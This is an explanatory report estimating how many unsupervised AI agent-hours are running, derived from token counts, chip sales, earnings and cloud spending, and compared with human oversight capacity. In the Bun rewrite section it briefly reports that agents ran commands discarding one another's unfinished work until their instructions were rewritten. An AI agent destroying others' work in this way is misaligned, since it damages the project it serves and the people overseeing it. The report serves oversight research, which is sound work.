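# Estimating how much autonomous AI agent work is running from public compute and cloud data

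## What is being counted, and how it could be inferred

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools let it act outside the model, for example by running code, reading files, searching the web or sending messages. Programmers took up agents first. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in a sample of its customers' traffic in early 2026, and no other field exceeded a few percent.

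Nobody publishes a count of the hours that agents work without a person watching. People want the number mainly to compare it with oversight capacity, which is how much agent activity people and automated monitors can review and stop in time. Even the companies that run the models know it only in part. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but had no reliable way to tell which requests from customers' software belonged to the same agent. Outsiders have to estimate the number from figures that companies release for other reasons, such as chip sales, earnings, prices and token statistics.

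### Why agents read far more than they write

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. At each inference step, the model takes in a prompt of input tokens and generates output tokens one after another. The output includes the model's reasoning. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic hide that reasoning from users but charge for it. Output counts are therefore higher than the visible text would suggest.

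*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. A program on the user's computer assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either answers or makes a tool call, a request for an outside action such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

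Codex resends everything because it keeps each request self-contained, so that the server need not hold a running conversation. At every step, then, the model reads the instructions, the request and every earlier tool call and result again. If the first prompt has *c* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then over *N* steps the model reads

> *Nc* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2

input tokens. Take an invented case with a first prompt of 20,000 tokens and 100 steps that add 1,000 tokens each. The conversation ends up about 120,000 tokens long, but the model has read 6.95 million. If it wrote 200 of the 1,000 tokens at each step, it wrote 20,000 in all and read almost 350 times as many. Doubling the number of steps to 200 raises the reading to 23.9 million tokens, more than three times as much, because the second term grows with the square of *N*.

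Caching makes this practical. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt, and when the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model reuses them and fully processes only the new text. The reused tokens are called cached tokens. Bolin explains that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. When the conversation nears the maximum length the model can take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary and continues.

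Cached tokens are cheap, but usage statistics count them again each time a request re-reads them. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) traced ten weeks of one engineer's ordinary work with Claude Code in the summer of 2026. Of 993 million tokens, 94.8% were cached, 4.9% were new text that the model processed and stored for later, and only 0.36% were output, so the model re-read about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. The average number of tokens re-read per step rose from 70,000 in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. These figures come from a single engineer, but *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study that also involved Claude Code, reports a similar pattern with an even higher ratio. There the model took in 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3% of them cached, and wrote 20.2 million, or roughly 750 input tokens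 for each output token. A token count can therefore be several hundred times larger if it includes everything the model reads as well as what it writes.

### Agent-hours, and two runs measured in them

The basic unit is the agent-hour, which is one agent working for one hour of clock time. Two large runs from September 2026 give a sense of its size.

In the first, OpenAI set agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, roughly 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, which comes to 880,000 agent-hours if all of them ran throughout. Some probably ran for less time, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, and the company moved agents over from other problems only after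 a group of nearly 100 had spent some 50 hours settling a related question. So 880,000 is an upper limit for the group that found the proof, and it excludes the other groups that OpenAI had working on the same and other problems. The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, including about 130 billion for the Navier–Stokes work.

In the second run, Anthropic's, copies of Claude Code searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and noticed an unknown enzyme system (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, put the number of agents at around 950. Hunt (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that the search lasted 21 hours. That makes about 20,000 agent-hours, again assuming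 that every agent ran from start to finish.

An agent-hour measures only how long an agent was running. OpenAI's agents ran for 880,000 agent-hours in four days. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours, but the agents did not necessarily do 440 years' worth of work.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Besides agent-hours, three other quantities turn up in discussions of how much agents work, often under the same name.

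- **Human-equivalent hours** measure the amount of work done. One such hour is the work that would take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent takes over it.
- **Agents running at once** is an average: agent-hours per day divided by 24. Spread over a full year, the 880,000 agent-hours of the Navier–Stokes run would be 100 agents running at once.
- **Unsupervised agent-hours** are agent-hours in which no person approves the actions before they take effect or follows them as they happen.

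Published figures mix the first of these with clock time more than any other pair. The evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, 99.9% of stretches of uninterrupted work ended within about 42 minutes. Anthropic compared the two figures and explained that METR's describes how hard a task is, while the other describes how long the agent ran. Tokens don't convert neatly into human time either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks for which experts had estimated how long a professional would need. The estimates predicted token use only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and one in nine of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task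 rated at under 15 minutes.

A single project shows how much the four can differ. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, a programmer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used programming tool of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the project took 11 days and describes 64 Claudes working in parallel. Had all 64 run for the full 11 days, they would have logged about 16,900 agent-hours. But *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that the main translation took only about two days, and 64 agents running for two days would log about 3,100 agent-hours. The other nine days went mostly to fixing errors and getting tests to pass, and the agent-hours they add depend on how many agents were running.

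Sumner judged that the rewrite would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. If "small" means three to five people, that is 6,000 to 10,000 human-equivalent hours, which could be more or fewer than the agent-hours. During the main translation, 64 agents ran at once, and the average over the 11 days was somewhere between 12 and 64. Averaged over a year, the project is equivalent to between a third of an agent and two agents running continuously.

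The unsupervised hours are the hardest to count. Sumner was in charge throughout, read outputs for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' instructions when something went wrong. He did not approve each action, and nobody could have followed 64 agents that at their peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Other Claudes reviewed every line, but that is not human supervision. About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, and Sumner rewrote their instructions afterwards. By the definition above, nearly all the hours of the main translation were unsupervised. Someone who counts any project with an attentive engineer as supervised would put the figure at zero.

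By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action, but Anthropic found that experienced users more often turn this off and step in when they see a problem. Some of them follow the agent as it works, and those hours count as supervised even though nobody approves anything. Others aren't watching. The two cases can look the same from outside, and the degree of human involvement can be in dispute even for a much-discussed run. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's scientists with only high-level direction of the enzyme search. Hunt reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, where a team had similar unpublished work, thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than that.

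### The core formula

Since nobody can count the agents directly, the calculation starts from tokens:

> unsupervised agent-hours = total tokens × agentic share ÷ tokens per agent-hour × unsupervised share

Agentic tokens are the tokens used by agents rather than by chat and other simple requests, and the agentic share is their fraction of all tokens. Dividing agentic tokens by the number of tokens an agent uses in an hour gives agent-hours, and the last term limits the count to unsupervised hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models process a trillion tokens a day, agents use half of them at 10 million tokens per agent-hour, and a fifth of the agent-hours are unsupervised. Then agents work 50,000 hours a day, 10,000 of them unsupervised, which is an average of about 420 unsupervised agents running at any moment.

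It is easy to use the wrong figures in this calculation. The total and the tokens per agent-hour have to include the same classes of token. Dividing the full token count of Vartziotis and colleagues by an hourly rate of output tokens alone would overstate the hours about 270-fold. The agentic share has to be a share of tokens, not of users or tasks. Bai and colleagues found that an agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. At that ratio, agents would use 92% of the tokens even if they handled only one task in a hundred. Similarly, the unsupervised share has to be a share of hours, because a few long unwatched runs can add up to more hours than many short sessions with a person at the keyboard.

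Tokens per agent-hour is an average over very uneven work. Bai and colleagues found that one run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. The average should be calculated as all agents' total tokens divided by their total hours, and a typical agent's rate may be quite different from it.

The formula only multiplies and divides, so an error in any term makes the result wrong by the same factor. If the token total is twice the true value, the estimated hours will be doubled too. An error factor is a convenient way to express this uncertainty. Dividing and multiplying an estimate by its error factor gives the ends of its 90% range, so an estimate of 100 with an error factor of 3 has a range of about 33 to 300.

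### Three routes to the number of tokens

The first term, total tokens, is the one for which public data are richest, and three routes lead to it.

One method starts from the number of AI chips in existence, which analysts estimate from reports by chip designers and the foundries that make their chips. They express this stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. They then subtract the part that companies use for training and divide the remaining computing power by the computation each token needs. This gives the most tokens the hardware could produce if the chips were fully used. Real output is lower because chips stand idle or wait for data. The research group Epoch AI used this method for OpenAI's GPT-5, with an allowance for such losses, and combined the result with a second calculation from usage statistics. In its estimate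 of how many human-equivalent workers the hardware could support, the top of the 90% range was about 750 times the bottom.

Some companies publish how many tokens they process. Only these figures measure usage directly, since the provider's servers count each request. Not every company publishes them, and those that do have their own rules about what to include, so the sum falls below the world total unless two companies count the same tokens. Users' own logs are a poorer substitute. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the main session's log records only the second agent's last step. Vartziotis and colleagues found that this log missed nine-tenths of the tokens used by such agents.

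The remaining method is to divide revenue by the average price per million tokens, blended across input, cached and output tokens because providers charge a different rate for each. *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents' costs, likewise notes that the number of tokens alone does not determine a bill. The result is an indirect estimate that covers only tokens somebody paid for, so it misses AI companies' own use, which occupies chips but brings in no revenue. The Bun rewrite used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens, worth around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, but Sumner works at Anthropic and did not have to pay, as the programmer Willison (2026) remarked. According to Live Science, OpenAI told reporters that an effort like its Navier–Stokes run, which was also the company's own use, would have cost a customer $15 million.

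The three routes can partly check one another. If published counts or revenue imply more tokens than the chips could have produced, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. An estimate below that limit is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, because if the limit is far above the true figure, even a very inaccurate estimate could fall below it.

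## From foundry and earnings reports to installed computing power

Estimating total tokens from chips requires a count of AI chips, which the companies that make and sell them do not publish. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. The designers' and sellers' financial accounts are more useful than TSMC's for estimating the count.

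### What the foundry's figures can show

TSMC publishes its revenue every month and splits it by platform every quarter. It groups AI chips under "high-performance computing" with processors for personal computers and ordinary servers, and only occasionally gives rounded figures for AI chips and their packaging. Much of the cost of an AI chip also goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that the most expensive component is high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TSMC joins this memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging.

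Packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An estimate based only on TSMC's silicon output could therefore include processors that still lacked packaging or memory. Packaging volumes are closer to the number of finished chips. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used them to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year, which fits well with the total Amazon later announced.

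TSMC's figures exclude Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain. The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The estimates differ fourfold, but Huawei made only about 6% of the year's AI chips.

### From revenue to chips

For chips that a company sells, the calculation is simple:

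> chips sold = revenue from the chips ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports most of the data needed for the first term. Its data-center revenue from computing, which it reports separately from networking, was $111 billion for February to October 2025. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI subtracts 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip generations using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each generation's revenue by its chip price. For the H100 and its close successor, the H200, it uses prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

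Prices are the less reliable input. Nvidia no longer publishes list prices, and many reported prices are for whole servers or racks. Analysts' estimates for racks of GB200s, from the newer Blackwell generation, range from $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, which includes the cost of networking equipment that Nvidia books separately.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI had calculated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% below it. Huang's numbers also don't quite fit Nvidia's accounts. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, but Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's reported revenue gives about $126 billion. Rounding might partly explain the gap.

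Counting Google's chips, called TPUs, takes an extra step because Google has mostly kept them for its own data centers and cloud customers. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue and has said that about 65–70% of it comes from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. No one publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the costs of silicon, memory and packaging, then allowing for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, this method gives a price of about $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700.

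Broadcom's latest reported quarter can serve as a worked example. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, the company had AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. If 65% of that came from accelerators, and all of them were Ironwoods, each of which counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, then

> $16.7 billion × 0.65 ÷ $12,000 ≈ 905,000 chips
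>
> 905,000 × 2.3 ≈ 2.1 million H100-equivalents

Using the ends of the ranges for price and accelerator share gives between 740,000 and 1.2 million chips, but not all of them were TPUs. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* notes that Broadcom is also shipping custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, as well as Ironwoods for Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* adds that shipments of a newer TPU, the 8i, began during the quarter. HSBC had forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, and applying that share reduces the count to about 705,000. The estimate for the quarter in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* falls between the reduced and original counts, at roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the computing power of the quarter before. This is only weak confirmation, because the worked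 example uses Epoch AI's price and accelerator share.

Estimates of computing power can depend more on which chips Broadcom shipped than on how many. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates, mainly because it concluded that Google had switched to new generations faster than previously assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their computing power by 36%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

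Amazon provides no revenue figure for the formula because it uses its Trainium chips itself or rents them out. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had identified roughly a million at two large campuses, using satellite images and Amazon's statements, and had to guess how many were elsewhere. A note in its January data reads "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M". In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's estimate was about 1.8 times that number, and its minimum of 2 million was also too high.

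### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips this different can't be added together directly, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents. An H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On that scale, a GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

Peak rates are theoretical specifications, and they suit training better than inference. Training usually depends on how fast a chip can calculate, while inference often depends on how fast it can move data in and out of memory, which peak rates don't measure. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by its separate index of inference performance, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Tracking agents by H100-equivalents alone would therefore miss much of the growth in capacity.

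Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, because many older, weaker chips offset the powerful new ones. For individual chips and quarters, most of Epoch's 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate. The total leaves out some smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, but the stock has grown so fast that old chips are only a small part of it.

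### From chips sold to chips running

A chip maker books its revenue when it delivers, and the chip may then spend months in a warehouse, at a server assembler or in a half-finished data center. The usual correction is to assume that the number of chips running today equals the number sold up to some earlier date. A lag of one quarter implies that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and a lag of two quarters implies about 12 million.

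A three-month lag matters this much because the stock tripled during 2025. In a market that grew 10% a year, the same lag would change the total by only 2 or 3%. There is little evidence on the true lag. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But early in 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months.

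Using a single lag for all chips is also a simplification. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. If the total stock of chips sold triples yearly, assuming a one-year lag for every chip would give an estimate of 33% running, when the true figure would be 56%.

There is no complete count for 2026, only growth rates. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total sold tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which means that companies bought about 13 million that year. If they buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total will reach about 53 million by the end of the year. About 42 million of those would be running if the lag is one quarter, or 33 million if it is two. These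 2026 figures are extrapolated, and growth may have slowed a little. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next-generation Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

### Two routes to OpenAI's computing power

Chip sales do not show who uses the chips, and most AI developers rent theirs. OpenAI's computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

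To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chip generations as Nvidia's sales, since OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 takes about 1,450 watts. A GB200 chip takes about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200 chips to equal about 1,210 H100s. The estimate depends on how many of the newer chips had reached OpenAI by December. For the end of 2025, it is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range accounts for a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other building loads, which would mean fewer chips.

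The second route starts from money:

> H100-equivalents = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's bill reflects the average number of chips over the year, and a company growing this fast has many more than that by December. The group therefore estimates OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of the year, then divides it by rental prices to get 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

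The two results differ by only 6%, which is informative because their likely errors are unrelated. Including cooling in the gigawatts would affect only the power-based estimate, while an unusual discount for OpenAI would affect only the one based on its cloud bill. Both estimates would be twice too high only if two separate mistakes coincided. The close match is still partly luck, since the same methods give 384,000 and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third apart. Both estimates probably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could raise the total by as much as a quarter. Comparing the estimates would not reveal this omission because they share it.

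### Anthropic and the rival's memo

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity for 2025 in the same way. The main evidence is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this powered Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100-equivalents per megawatt than the other chips. It estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

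OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, so the memo's figure for Anthropic may be too low. But the spending evidence suggests it is too high. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo gives it 74% of OpenAI's power. Scaling the estimate for OpenAI down to 42% would leave Anthropic with only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Cheaper chips or a fleet that grew mostly late in the year could explain part of the gap.

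Data center capacity supports the higher figure. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents in Trainium2 chips, and another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips, so a total as low as 700,000 is hard to believe. But the evidence for Anthropic's total is much weaker than the evidence for OpenAI's, for which two independent methods gave nearly the same answer.

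Spending has become a poorer guide to computing power in 2026 because prices now vary so much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. At $1.34 per H100-equivalent-hour, which Epoch estimates Meta was paying at the end of 2025, that would rent 3.4 million H100-equivalents. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or $4.50 an hour for each. At that price, the same spending would rent only 1 million. Anthropic has both older contracts and expensive new ones, so the true number is probably somewhere between.

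### Who uses the chips, and how much goes to inference

For developers inside larger companies, the difficulty is to separate their share from everything else the parent company does with its chips. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity it disclosed |
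| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements on its data centers |

Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running. Its finance chief has said around half of its computing power for machine learning goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half served Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, or 46% overall. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing power. Once Gemini's consumer use is added, that estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement.

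The main competing use for Meta's AI chips is its recommender system, which chooses the posts and advertisements people see. Industry analysts, in offhand remarks on a podcast in mid-2025, thought that recommenders used 50–60% of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI assigns about half of the chips to Meta's AI laboratory and describes its reasoning as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million running with a one-quarter lag. With a two-quarter lag, the world total drops to 12 million, but the figures for Google and Meta drop too, so the five account for a little under half. Epoch AI also concludes that they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Smaller developers and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download, use part of the rest, and some of those models work as agents. Other chips produce no language-model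 tokens because they generate images and video, control robots or run biology models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably gained share since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending, and Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

Only part of a developer's computing power serves its users. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's split from press reports. Revenue of $4.5 billion at a gross margin of 40% implies that inference cost $2.7 billion. The company spent another $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, so inference was about 40% of its computing spending.

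Applying those shares to the estimates in the table gives about 870,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI's inference and 480,000 for Anthropic's. The total, about 1.35 million, is 8% of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. This figure is rough because it applies shares of a whole year's spending to the chips in use in December. Comparable shares for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not public.

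These shares also use the companies' accounting categories, in which inference means the cost of serving customers. When a developer uses its own agents for research, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem, the chips are doing inference in the technical sense, but the cost would normally count as research and development. Agents could therefore use more computing power than the inference share indicates.

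## From computing power to the most tokens it could produce

The simplest way to turn computing power into tokens is to divide it by the arithmetic one token takes. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. To process a token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Many current models activate only a small part of their parameters for any one token. So

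> tokens per day = peak operations per day × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

where utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak rate that goes into useful work.

In October 2025, Epoch AI applied this method to OpenAI and its GPT-5 model. It estimated that OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, which could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day at their peak rate. Assuming the chips achieved 5–30% of that rate, Epoch AI estimated that they performed around 10²⁵ operations a day. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's size, so Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters and therefore needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. These figures give roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

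That range reflects only the uncertainty about the model's size. Utilization is also uncertain, by a factor of six, and combining the extremes of both gives about 7 to 250 trillion tokens a day. The estimate is also out of date. With the 870,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI probably had for inference at the end of 2025, the same assumptions give 12 to 450 trillion.

### Why reading and writing have different limits

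The formula treats all tokens alike, but chips process input and output tokens differently. In the input stage, called prefill, they process all the new tokens in parallel. They load each parameter from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so most of the time goes to arithmetic. In the output stage, called decoding, each token depends on the one before, and the chips have to load the parameters again for every step. Most of the time then goes to moving data, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory.

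Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one chip runs a model that uses all its parameters and the prompts are short:

> time per output step = max(*pN* ÷ *W*, 2*Nb* ÷ *C*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *p* the bytes per parameter, *W* the memory bandwidth, *C* the operations per second and *b* the batch size (the number of requests the chip serves together). The first term is the time to load the parameters, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so the slower one determines how long a step takes.

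Batch size appears only in the second term. Loading the parameters takes the same time for one request as for a hundred, so adding requests adds no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the loading, which happens when *b* = *pC* ÷ 2*W*. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) uses a bandwidth of about 3.6 trillion bytes per second for an H100. With one byte per parameter, the break-even batch is then about 275 requests, so a chip serving a single request would use less than 0.4% of its arithmetic capacity.

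Long contexts slow both stages. To process a token, a model compares it with all the earlier ones in a step called attention. For every token the model writes, the chips have to load the stored results for those earlier tokens from memory. Larger batches don't reduce this loading per request, because each request has its own context. The chips can load the parameters once for a batch of two hundred requests, but they still have to load each request's context separately.

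The slowdown with longer contexts appears in real use, though not everywhere. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers worked with Claude Code and Codex. Codex typically produced about 43 output tokens per second with contexts of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens, but about 29 with contexts near 185,000. Claude's speed barely changed until the longest contexts. Speeds varied widely at every context length, so length was only one of several things affecting speed.

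### Epoch AI's estimate of capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) builds these limits into an estimate for much of the world's hardware. It assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s were enough for about 48,000 racks of 72 chips and made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate also requires that each user receive at least 35 output tokens per second. This speed is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 for Claude and 34 for Codex.

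For reading, the time for arithmetic is

> input length × *b* × (parameter operations per token ÷ 4-bit rate + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit rate)

and for writing, the time for moving data is

> output length × (bytes of parameters + *b* × bytes of stored context per request) ÷ memory bandwidth

Take requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Kimi's parameters occupy 500 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes per second, so loading them takes 0.87 milliseconds, or about 869 for the whole output. Loading the stored context adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request. The arithmetic for reading and writing takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request. Providers can read some requests while writing the answers to others, which lets the two kinds of work overlap:

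> time to finish a batch = max(1.5*b*, 869 + 0.5*b*) milliseconds

The rack produces about 1,150 output tokens per second with one request, 109,000 with 100 simultaneous requests, and 667,000 with 869. Beyond that point, arithmetic speed limits output, so a larger batch only makes each request take longer. When the input grows to 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that limit at 130 requests.

The full calculation also includes speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them in a single step. Under ideal conditions, the calculation gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second for a rack. To correct for real conditions, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The uncorrected predictions were on average five times too high, though the error was smaller at high throughput.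 The predictions fit best when chips were assumed to reach 65% of their peak arithmetic rate and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These assumptions reduced the estimate for a rack to 400,000 tokens per second. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because the largest test systems were much smaller than a full rack.

The table gives the results for all 48,000 racks. The last two columns follow from Epoch AI's figures. "Implied utilization" is the utilization at which the simple formula, using the chips' 4-bit rate, would give the same answer.

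| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 27% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion | 10% |

Context length alone changes the maximum output 40-fold. A factor of 16 arises because the model processes 16 times as much input for each output token, and the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the extra computation attention requires. The maximum for input and output combined changes less than threefold. An analyst who is unsure how long agents' contexts are will therefore make a much smaller error by estimating total tokens than by estimating output.

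All three implied utilizations fall within the 5–30% range that Epoch AI assumed in 2025. The simple formula is therefore usable for requests that the chips process from scratch, as long as utilization is set lower for long contexts.

### What caching does to the limit

Agents' requests rarely have to be processed from scratch. Epoch AI assumed that every request was a single exchange with nothing cached, and that agentic coding requests averaged 25,000 input tokens. Later measurements of input length are much higher. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded Claude Code sessions, in which the median request to one model had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

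Most of that input is cached. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected contained 187 million output tokens and 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 95.7% were cached and 2.34 billion were not. For each token it wrote, the model took in 294 tokens but fully processed only about 12.5. By that measure, processing an agent's input takes about as much computation per output token as processing the input of a request with 12,500 uncached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Caching doesn't reduce the work of writing in the same way, because the chips still have to load the whole context for every output token, and at an average step the context was about 154,000 tokens long.

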